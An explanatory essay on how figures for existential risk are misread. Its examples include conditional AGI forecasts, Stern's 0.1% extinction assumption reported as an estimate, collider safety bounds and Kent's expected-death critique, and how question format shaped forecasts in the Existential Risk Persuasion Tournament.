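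If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI will be developed, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it is developed, her unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is 50% × 80%, or 40%. Summarizing such answers as "experts expect AGI by 2050" wrongly implies that the unconditional chance is 50%. Her unconditional median is the date by which her conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% × 80% is 50%. If she spreads the later half of her conditional forecast evenly between 2050 and 2100, that date is around 2062.

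The gap widens as arrival becomes less certain. If a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2100, and her median date conditional on that arrival is 2050, then she gives AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2050 and has no unconditional median before 2100. Two forecasters can give the same conditional median even though one thinks AGI is twice as likely to arrive by then as the other does. The published figures are also medians of the answers to separate questions, so even the 40% may not match what a typical member of the panel believes.

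The question also concerned the panel's future judgement, so the 80% is the chance that most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute had already had to reword a result from a question of this type, which it first reported as a plain probability, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, its post about the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the corrected wording, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say, by 2030, that AI most closely matches a "rapid" scenario of progress. That 23% is a share of people. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

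## Estimates, upper bounds and modelling assumptions

Even a figure with a clear outcome, period and condition may be a best estimate, an upper bound or a modelling assumption, and only a best estimate is someone's opinion of how likely a catastrophe is. Ord's 1 in 10,000 for natural risk over the next hundred years is a best estimate, the probability he considers most reasonable given what he knows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' 0.7% per century, which they derived from how long humans have survived, is an upper bound. They think the natural extinction rate is very unlikely to be higher, but it could be far lower. The Stern Review's 0.1% a year is a modelling assumption, which Nicholas Stern and his team chose so that they could run an economic model.

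Ord co-wrote the paper that gives the 0.7% upper bound, which is 70 times his own estimate of 0.01%. The two figures are consistent because the estimate is below the bound. Listing both as "estimates of natural risk" would make Ord seem to disagree sharply with himself.

Adding upper bounds gives an upper bound on the total, not an estimate of it. If researchers can show only that each of ten hazards poses a risk of at most 1%, the total is at most 10%, but it could be zero. A modelling assumption can be useful even if the modeller thinks it is false, provided that the error either doesn't affect the conclusion or makes it harder to reach.

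### Why Stern needed an extinction rate

Economists discount later benefits partly because people will probably be richer in the future, so an extra pound will add less to their welfare. Stern accepted that reason. Many economists also discount welfare itself, so that the same amount of happiness counts for less if it comes later. Stern saw no ethical justification for caring less about people because they will be born later. He accepted discounting welfare only because future people might not exist, in which case a policy couldn't benefit them.

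Suppose a policy would add an amount of welfare U in year t if humanity is still around. At a constant extinction rate of 0.1% a year, the chance that humanity lasts that long is exp(−0.001t), the survival formula for a constant rate. The expected benefit is therefore:

U × exp(−0.001t)

The Stern Review discounts future welfare at 0.1% a year, so welfare a hundred years from now counts for 90.5% as much as welfare today, and welfare a thousand years from now for 37%. An economist who discounted welfare at the same rate out of impatience would use the same formula, but the Stern Review's discount factor for a given date is also the probability that humanity survives to that date.

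Without discounting, an endless future would contain infinite welfare, and the model could not rank policies. If welfare is the same every year, the whole future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 0.1% (1 ÷ 0.001), but only about 67 years at 1.5%.

In an appendix, Stern tabulated the chance of extinction that various discount rates would imply if extinction risk were the only reason for discounting. A rate of 0.1% a year implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, and 1.5% implies a 78% chance. Stern used the table to argue against high rates. Few economists who discount welfare at 1.5% a year believe that humanity will probably be extinct in a hundred years, so they need some other justification for the rate.

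Stern remarked that even 0.1% seemed high, and that if it had been true in the past, it would be remarkable that humanity had lasted so long. At that annual rate, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be exp(−200), or about 1 in 10^87. The chance of surviving even the 10,000 years since farming began would be about 1 in 22,000.

That calculation shows that 0.1% can't have been the long-run rate, but it could still be right for the present, because nuclear weapons and other human-made dangers are recent. However, Stern did not derive the number from an analysis of those dangers.

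The high value was cautious for his purpose. He wanted to show that it is worth paying now to prevent climate damage later, and a higher rate makes later damage count for less. If the true extinction rate is only 0.01% a year, his case is stronger. As an estimate of extinction risk, though, 0.1% a year is alarming.

### How the assumption became a headline

Ten years later, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) used the number in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation. One of those colleagues, Snyder-Beattie, later co-wrote the paper on the natural extinction rate. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) describes what happened to the number next. A journalist had asked Sandman, a risk communication consultant, about the controversy.

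According to Sandman, the text of the report said the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction, a word he considers technically accurate but misleading. A full-page quotation elsewhere in the report called the number an "estimate" and added that, if it was correct, human extinction posed more than five times the risk of death that car crashes did for a typical person. Other passages, none of which got a full page, made clear that nobody can robustly estimate the annual risk of extinction.

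Robinson Meyer reported the comparison in The Atlantic on 29 April 2016, in *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016). The "typical person" became "the average American", and the comparison now covered a lifetime. Other outlets changed the claim further:

- Slashdot's *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely* attributed the 0.1% to the Global Challenges Foundation and described it as the risk of extinction from climate change or an accidental nuclear war. Stern had meant extinction from any cause.
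- Geier (2016), in *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes*, gave an American's lifetime chance of dying in a crash as 1 in 120, "or a 1.2% chance". One in 120 is 0.83%.
- BioEdge's *The end is nigh!* credited "scientists" with a risk of 0.1% a year, and perhaps as much as 0.2%.
- The Irish Times' *Apocalypse soon* gave the same range without naming anybody, and followed it with a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. That is the result for 0.1% only. At 0.2% a year, the chance would be 18%.
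- Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* put the chance of dying in a car crash at "at least 9.5 times lower" than that of dying in an extinction event.

A critic on Tumblr pointed out that Stern had never offered 0.1% as an empirical estimate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues published errata that accepted the point and linked to the critique, and they persuaded The Atlantic to correct its article. In its correction, the magazine acknowledged that it had presented a modelling assumption as "a vetted scholarly estimate", but it misstated the 0.1% assumption as "the .01 chance of human extinction per year".

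Sandman noticed that the correction was also wrong. It gave the annual risk as .01, but 0.1% is .001, so it overstated the assumption tenfold. At .01 a year, the chance of human extinction within a century would be 63%. A reader who assumed that a percent sign was missing would get 0.01% a year, which is ten times too low. That is roughly an American's annual risk of dying in a car crash, so the figure would not seem startling.

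Sandman gives another example of an assumption that reporters took for a forecast. In 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran a set of assumptions about pandemic flu through a program called FluAid, which produced a range of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. The media widely reported this as the agency's prediction for bird flu.

### The car-crash comparison with matching periods

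The figures for Americans in both Meyer's and Geier's articles start from a 1 in 9,395 annual chance of dying in a crash. Multiplying by about 78 years gives the lifetime figure of 1 in 120. The table compares these with Stern's rate over the same periods. It also includes a global version based on the World Health Organization's figure of 17.4 road deaths per 100,000 people in 2013, which covers pedestrians and motorcyclists as well as people in cars.

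| Period and place | Extinction at 0.1% a year | Road death | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, United States | 0.1% | 0.011% | 9.4 |
| A 78-year life, United States | 7.5% | 0.83% | 9.0 |
| One year, worldwide | 0.1% | 0.017% | 5.7 |
| A 70-year life, worldwide | 6.8% | 1.2% | 5.6 |

The ratio hardly depends on whether the comparison is annual or lifetime, as long as both sides use the same period. It depends much more on which country's or region's road death figures are used. "More than five times" fits the worldwide figures well and may have come from them. Sandman, using rounded American figures, calculated a ratio of ten and concluded that the report had been careful not to overstate its case.

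Comparing risks over different periods distorts their ratio. The 9.5% risk of extinction over a century is 11 times an American's 0.83% lifetime risk of dying in a crash, but this ratio is inflated because a century is longer than a life. Comparing the same 9.5% with the annual risk of dying in a crash gives a ratio of nearly 900.

So the arithmetic of the original claim was roughly right, and the problem was the 0.1%. An American is more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash if the extinction rate is above 1 in 9,395 a year, or about 1.1% per century. The median participant in the 2008 Oxford survey gave a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, which converts to about 0.23% a year and would make death in an extinction event more than 20 times as likely as death in a car crash. Somebody could defend the comparison with an estimate like that, but not with Stern's number, because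 it was an assumption.

Sandman notes that the 2016 report was about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of the world's population, which must be at least as likely as extinction. He treats this as another reason to think the comparison is cautious. But a person would usually survive a catastrophe that killed only a tenth of humanity. If such a catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year, a typical person's annual risk of dying in it would be 0.1%, the same as from a 0.1% annual chance of extinction.

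### The Treasury's catastrophe allowance

The British government's own discount rate contains a number that is even easier to misread. The Treasury's Green Book tells civil servants how to compare the costs and benefits of public projects. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), by an economics consultancy, gives its formula for the discount rate r as:

r = δ + L + μg

Here δ (delta) is pure time preference, or impatience, and L is an allowance for catastrophe. The last term accounts for people getting richer: g is the growth of consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people consume more. The total is 3.5% a year after inflation for the first 30 years of a project and declines after that. The 2022 edition sets δ at 0.5%, L at 1%, μ at 1 and g at 2%.

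L covers much more than extinction, so its 1% value is not an annual extinction risk, which would imply a 63% chance of humanity dying out within a century. The 2003 edition of the British government's Green Book defined L as the likelihood of an event so devastating that it would eliminate the returns from a project, or alter them radically and unpredictably. Its examples were major wars, natural disasters and technological advances that make a project obsolete early. A new form of transport, for instance, could make a railway worthless without threatening human survival.

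The Treasury's 1% is ten times Stern's rate because the two numbers cover different events, so the difference does not imply a disagreement about human extinction. Oxera's *Social time preference rate for use in long term discounting* (2018) discusses L under another name, "changing life chances", which suggests the odds that people will live to enjoy the benefits.

The symbols add to the confusion because both formulas use δ. In Stern's formula it is the extinction rate and excludes impatience, whereas in the Green Book's it is impatience, and L includes the risk of catastrophe. A reader who compares Stern's δ of 0.1% with the Green Book's 0.5% may wrongly conclude that the Treasury thinks extinction is five times as likely as Stern did.

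### A bound on the risk from a particle collider

In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven began its experiments, some people worried that it might destroy the Earth. The scenario that physicists examined most closely involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract ordinary nuclei and fuse with them, growing until it consumed the planet. Physicists have good theoretical reasons to think this can't happen. Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence that did not depend entirely on the theory.

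Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and some of the collisions resemble those in the collider. If such collisions easily produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist. In their report for Brookhaven, Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to calculate an upper bound on the risk. Dar and colleagues, at the European laboratory CERN, reasoned similarly from stars. Strangelets made in space would sometimes destroy a star, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to be common. The CERN group's main result was that the chance of a rapid catastrophe during ten years of operation was below 2 × 10^−8, or 1 in 50 million.

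Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to how both groups described their results. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied the bound by the roughly 6 billion people then alive:

2 × 10^−8 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

Kent argued that officials would never have authorised the experiment if they had known it would kill 120 members of the public. He thinks society should consider a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone at least as bad as the certain loss of 120 lives. A bound that allows a risk of that size therefore does not show that the experiment is safe.

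The figure of 120 deaths is itself only an upper bound. Kent stresses that the two reports are consistent with a risk of exactly zero, and that the risk is zero if current theory is correct. Saying "the collider would kill 120 people on average" would turn his bound into an estimate, much as the 2016 report turned Stern's assumption into one. Kent was asking whether the bound alone would be reassuring, and he tests this by imagining that the risk equals the bound. If nobody would run the experiment at that risk, the case for safety has to rest on something other than the bound.

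Busza and colleagues calculated three bounds, using assumptions of varying caution about how collisions produce strangelets. They tightened all three by a factor of ten in the second version of their report.

| Assumptions about strangelet production | First version, over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound | Revised version, over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
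| Least cautious | 2 × 10^−10 | 1.2 | 2 × 10^−11 | 0.12 |
| Intermediate | 2 × 10^−5 | 120,000 | 2 × 10^−6 | 12,000 |
| Most cautious | 10^−4 | 600,000 | 10^−5 | 60,000 |

In the first version, they described the lower two rows as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, they removed the phrase and declined to judge what risk would be acceptable, saying that the theoretical arguments were compelling enough by themselves. Kent accepted this as an adequate scientific response but was less happy about the politics, because he understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version.

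The revision lowered the least cautious bound to less than one expected death, but the most cautious bound was still 60,000. Tegmark and Bostrom's later limit on natural catastrophes, based on the age of the Earth, is one per billion years. If that were the actual rate, a population of 6 billion would face 6 expected deaths a year, or 60 over the collider's ten years.

### What the bounds did not rule out

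Dar and colleagues also wrote that, given their bound, running the collider for 500 million years would be safe. The bound does not support that claim. Over 50 million decades, a risk of 2 × 10^−8 per decade gives a cumulative hazard of 50 million × 2 × 10^−8 = 1, so at the bound the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in those years would be 1 − exp(−1), or 63%.

Kent guesses at how Busza and colleagues came to find a risk of 1 in 10,000 comfortable. On their most cautious assumptions, if the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have created at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of escaping them all would be exp(−10,000), so its survival effectively rules out near-certain catastrophe. But if the collider's risk is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon falls to one, and the Moon's chance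 of surviving is exp(−1), or 37%, so its survival would not be surprising.

All the bounds in the table have this weakness, because each one, calculated from Busza and colleagues' figures, is the risk at which the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. A reader who wants to reject only risks that would have given the Moon less than a 5% chance needs bounds three times higher, since exp(−3) is about 5%. The most cautious revised bound would then be 3 × 10^−5, which allows 180,000 expected deaths. An upper bound should therefore be reported with its confidence level, as a probability is with its period.

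These numbers are easy to get wrong. In July 2015 Kent added a note to his paper saying that he had misstated the most cautious of Busza and colleagues' bounds by a factor of two, both in earlier drafts and in the published version.

The bounds also depend on the physics behind them. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument for the 1 in 50 million bound contains a mistake, and that the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it did. These numbers are invented, but a possible mistake of this kind would add 1 in 10 million to the risk, five times the bound. Kent argues more generally that nobody can validly infer a very small bound without being very confident in the assumptions. In his view, theory can't simply supply that confidence, because the bounds rely on some of the same theory.

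### Expected deaths as a unit

Expected deaths are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The unit helps with risks too small to grasp intuitively. Kent notes that an American's annual risk of dying in a shark attack is about 2 × 10^−8, which most people ignore. A catastrophe with the same probability that would kill everyone on Earth amounts to 120 expected deaths.

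The leader of the CERN panel, Alvaro de Rujula, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. This is an ordinary step in risk analysis, but the result leaves out information. Sandman compares a hazard that kills 50 people a year across a country with one that has a 1 in 10 chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 at some point in the next decade. Both come to 50 expected deaths a year, so a reader given only that number can't tell which hazard it describes. Yet people tend to accept the scattered deaths but not the threat to the neighbourhood.

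A figure for expected deaths also needs a stated period. Kent's 120 is for ten years, or 12 a year. The figure also depends on the population, so the same bound would allow about 160 expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today. The unit doesn't work for catastrophes that don't kill people, such as a permanent dystopia. It also fails for Dar and colleagues' other scenario, in which strangelets might take most of another billion years to consume the Earth and everyone now alive could die of old age first.

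Counting future people changes the result far more than any of these adjustments. In what he calls a crude calculation, Kent assumes a population of 10 billion, lifespans of 100 years and another billion years on Earth, which gives 10^17 future lives. At the bound of 1 in 50 million, the expected loss rises from 120 lives to 2 billion, and nearly all of the increase comes from the assumption about how long humanity would otherwise last.

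To find an acceptable level of risk, Kent looked at British rules for nuclear waste, which treat a risk of more than one in a million a year as too high even when an accident would probably kill only about five people. For a catastrophe that killed everyone, the same number of expected deaths corresponds to a risk of about 10^−15 a year. When he includes future lives, he gets 10^−22. He concedes that a full cost-benefit analysis might justify a looser standard, because physics experiments can lead to discoveries that save lives.

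Some people at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, which Kent put at roughly 10^−9 a year. Dar and colleagues' main bound is 2 × 10^−9 a year, so it narrowly fails even this test. Kent rejects the test, arguing that an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one.

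One such figure concerns the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had decided beforehand to stop if the chance was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could find no such calculation. The wartime report on the question argues from physical principles that the reaction could not sustain itself, and gives no probability. When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

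## How the form of the question changes the answer

Most figures for existential risk are people's answers to questions, and a small change to the question can change the answer a lot. The best-documented answers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The pandemic forecasts that Clancy converted into annual rates came from this tournament. All of its findings about artificial intelligence predate the release of ChatGPT.

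### How the tournament worked

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate, biological threats or existential risk in general. Clancy describes four rounds. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, where they argued and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the merged teams argued and revised again. Finally, the merged teams read other teams' forecasts and arguments and made their last changes. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the process.

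*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that ordinary forecasting contests work poorly for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and few short-run events can stand in for the long-run outcome. The organisers therefore offered prizes for accuracy only on questions that end by 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicts the other participants' answers and earns more for getting close. They also gave prizes for good written explanations.

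Extinction meant that the world's population fell below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. The extinction threshold affected how people reasoned. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, quotes a team which noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes alone number about ten thousand. If only those tribes survived a disaster, the population would still be about twice the threshold. That argument would be much weaker if the question were about existential catastrophe, since the survivors might never rebuild.

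*The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, overlooks this difference when it compares the tournament's results with Ord's 1 in 6, which it describes as a chance of extinction by 2100. Some of the gap between Ord's estimate and the participants' therefore comes from the different questions they answered.

### The annual rates behind the forecasts

The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a catastrophe, the figures were 9% and 20%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, at one point gave the AI figures as 6% and 1% when he spoke to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger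 on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, but those are the figures for extinction from any cause.

Hadshar gives medians for three dates. The table converts them into an annual rate for each interval by the method Clancy used for the pandemic forecasts, counting eight years from the end of the tournament to the end of 2030.

| Extinction forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Rate per year to 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
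|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.0013% | 0.015% | 0.014% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.000013% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.00013% | 0.00045% | 0.0013% |
| Non-human causes, superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% | 0.00005% | 0.00005% | 0.00006% |

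Only the last row fits a constant hazard, and it is also the only row where one makes sense. Its rate is about 0.005% per century, which is half of Ord's estimate for natural risk and below the lowest of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bounds.

The superforecasters' rate for AI rises more than a hundredfold after 2030 and almost fivefold again after 2050. The AI experts' rate rises about twentyfold and then falls by more than a quarter, so they thought the middle decades of the century were the most dangerous. The superforecasters' rate for all causes rises more than tenfold and then levels off. Spreading their 1% evenly over the years to 2100 would give about 0.1% by 2030, ten times their actual forecast. As with the pandemic forecasts, uncertainty about a constant rate can't explain the increases.

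The row for nuclear war is odd because the implied annual rate of extinction grows tenfold while the rate of catastrophe holds steady and then declines. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, which implies annual rates of 0.063%, 0.067% and 0.045% over the successive periods. The medians imply that about 1 in 500 nuclear catastrophes before 2030 would cause extinction, but about 1 in 35 after 2050. Larger arsenals or worse weapons might explain some of that increase. Forecasters who consider extinction "practically impossible" may also write 0.001% for one date and 0.01% for another without much reason for the difference.

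### Totals and parts

The tournament asked about total risk separately instead of adding up the causes, so the two can be compared. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100:

| Cause | Extinction | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Other non-human causes | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
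| Sum | 0.47% | 7.98% |
| Stated total | 1% | 9.05% |

Superforecasters' estimates for individual hazards add up to nearly their total risk of catastrophe but less than half of their total risk of extinction. Hazards missing from the list would have to pose a risk of about 0.5%, more than AI, to make up the difference. The gap was proportionally larger for extinction by 2050, with AI, nuclear war and non-human causes adding up to 0.04% and a stated total of 0.3%. That sum leaves out pathogens, but they would add little, since the forecasters gave them only 0.012% for the whole period to 2100.

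The medians in the table may also fail to add up because they come from different people. The two pathogen rows also come from a survey after the tournament. The institute had kept those questions out of the tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. The experts' figures are harder to compare because each hazard had its own specialists. The AI experts' 3% and the biosecurity experts' 1% for engineered pathogens make up 4 of the 6 percentage points in the total for all experts.

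A well-known finding in psychology would predict the opposite gap. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994, in *Support Theory: A Nonextensional Representation of Subjective Probability*. In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that somebody can think of for a description A, and s(B) is the strength for its alternative, the judged probability of A is:

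s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People tend to judge an event more probable when it is split into named parts. In one experiment, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

The tournament doesn't refute support theory. Tversky and Koehler's parts included "other", so they covered every natural cause, but the tournament had no row for other ways to go extinct. The 2008 Oxford survey had no such row either, and its parts also fell short of its total. Support theory still matters for designing these surveys, because splitting "AI" into five scenarios and adding up the answers would probably give a higher figure than a single question about AI, even if nobody's view of the danger had changed.

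### Percentages and odds

The institute also put its questions to 912 college graduates, and then tested whether the answer format affected their estimates. In the original survey, respondents gave a percentage. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of known probabilities and then filled in X in "1 in X". The examples included tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning in a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

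| Median answer | As a percentage | As odds, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Probably neither column shows what the graduates really thought. Odds of 1 in 15 million would make human extinction this century less likely than a given baby becoming president, and are about 650 times lower than the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from non-human causes alone. But people seldom use percentages for anything much rarer than 1 in 100, so someone who only means "possible, but very unlikely" may write 1% or 2%.

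The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so either could have caused the drop. Seeing several very rare events may draw people towards very large values of X, much as a percentage scale draws them towards whole numbers. The effects could be separated by adding one group that answers in percentages after seeing the rare events and another that gives odds after seeing only common ones, such as rolling a five with a fair die.

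Until someone separates the effects of answer format and examples, a survey of very small probabilities should publish both along with its median, because either could change the result by far more than sampling error does. Comparisons within one format seem more stable. The graduates' figure for all causes was 2.5 times their figure for AI in percentages and twice their figure for AI in odds, though both figures were lower in the odds format by a factor of more than half a million.

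Estimates vary widely even when all of them are given as percentages. Rethink Priorities (2024) cites its own earlier survey, in which the median American respondent gave AI around a 15% chance of causing extinction by 2100. That is more than seven times the graduates' 2%, although the most common answer was only about 1%.

The format probably affects superforecasters and experts less than the public. They work with probabilities more often, and many of the experts had settled views before the tournament. The superforecasters evidently did not limit themselves to whole percentages, since their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million. But the effect on both groups could still be large, given that the effect on the public is nearly a millionfold. In the tournament's data, the superforecasters' highest answer on AI by 2100 is about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero answer.

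Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. Most evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions whose true answers lie between 20% and 80%.

### One trip or a lifetime of driving

The period in a question also matters when the risk is an ordinary one and people don't have to estimate it. In 1978 Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein published *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, on why so few American drivers wore seat belts. The chance of dying was about 1 in 3.5 million on any one trip, which is easy to ignore, but roughly 1% over fifty years of driving, or about 40,000 trips. The chance of at least one disabling injury rose from 1 in 100,000 per trip to about 33% over the same fifty years. People who considered the lifetime figures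 were more favourable towards seat belts than those who considered a single trip, though this difference in attitudes doesn't show that they wore them more often.

Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found a similar effect with floods in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (2006). Participants who were told the risk over a longer period, such as thirty years, saw more danger than those who were told the risk for one year. A house on the edge of the 100-year flood zone can therefore seem safe if its owner reads that the annual risk is 1%, but threatened if the owner reads that the risk over a 30-year mortgage is 26%.

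In these experiments, the researchers supplied the probability and measured the reaction. When people estimate the probability themselves, asking about a longer period may change the risk they have in mind as well as the number they give. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports an online survey of 395 people in the United States, whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. At a constant rate, a 1% risk over 50 years would imply about 2% over 100 and 9.6% over 500.

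Those medians imply an annual rate of 0.02% for the first fifty years, 0.08% for the next fifty and 0.04% for the four centuries after that. Respondents may expect danger to peak in the second half of the coming century, or 1, 5 and 20 may be the round numbers that come to mind for "small", "a bit more" and "quite a lot more". The medians fit both explanations, so an annual rate calculated from them could describe a belief that few respondents hold.

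### Why the two groups disagreed

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account of the tournament. It reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, did not materially change either group's views.

Astral Codex Ten doubts that the incentives were to blame. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, but most of the prize money was for other things, and a participant had little to gain from shading an answer between 0.4% and 3%. The essay gives more weight to complaints from Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried more about AI than most. He noticed nobody on his teams with substantial machine learning expertise, and he thought that 59 questions spread the discussion too thin. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI came from different views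 of how powerful it would become this century.

A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median risk estimate for 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the groups' estimates fell only from about nine to six, so doubts about whether AGI would arrive can't be the main reason for the gap.

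Even in that comparison, the two questions are worded differently. The original was about extinction caused by AI, whereas Hadshar gives the later one as "the probability of human extinction", assuming AGI, which literally covers every cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1% without that assumption, so a literal reader might conclude that assuming AGI made no difference to their estimate. Most participants probably understood that the later question was about AI, but some of the apparent fourfold increase could come from those who didn't.

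Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, gives some support to the lower forecasts. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%. But that group of experts contained only five people. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting the answers of other superforecasters, whom many of them knew, and that is a different skill from predicting events.

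The institute later brought together 22 people for a longer discussion of AI. The worried participants put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments, but hardly converged. He therefore rejects the idea that the groups had simply failed to engage. They also largely agreed about the technology, and both gave a chance of around 90% that AI will surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. Answering the most useful question that anyone could expect to settle by 2030 would, on average, close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

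The two groups were much closer on a question that covered the next thousand years and counted a wider set of bad outcomes, including a fall of at least half in the population together with a large drop in wellbeing. The worried group answered 40% and the sceptics 30%. Karger concludes that they disagree mainly about when AI will become dangerous. That may be right, but the question changed both the period and the outcomes, so we can't tell from the answers how much each change contributed. At a constant rate, the sceptics' 0.1% would grow to only about 1.3% over a thousand years. They must expect the hazard to rise a great deal, or think most of the danger lies in outcomes short of extinction, or both.

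He also thinks some of the disagreement goes beyond AI, because participants who were pessimistic about one hazard tended to be pessimistic about others. Participants may disagree about how fragile the world is. They may also use the low end of a probability scale differently, which would push all of a person's answers in the same direction.

### What happened to the near-term forecasts

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

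Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same results. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

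The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they actually did. The superforecasters had expected less change than the experts had, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

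Individual forecasters did not outscore a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen. The same rule would forecast survival every year if applied to extinction, so its good score is no reason to rely on it for a question about 2100.

Superforecasters' poor record on AI progress is a weaker reason to doubt their low figures for AI risk than it seems, because the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Astral Codex Ten also reports that when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most did not want to change their forecasts. Those conversations took place more than three years ago. The institute's June 2026 survey asked newer questions about when AGI will arrive, but the answers don't provide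 an updated forecast of extinction.

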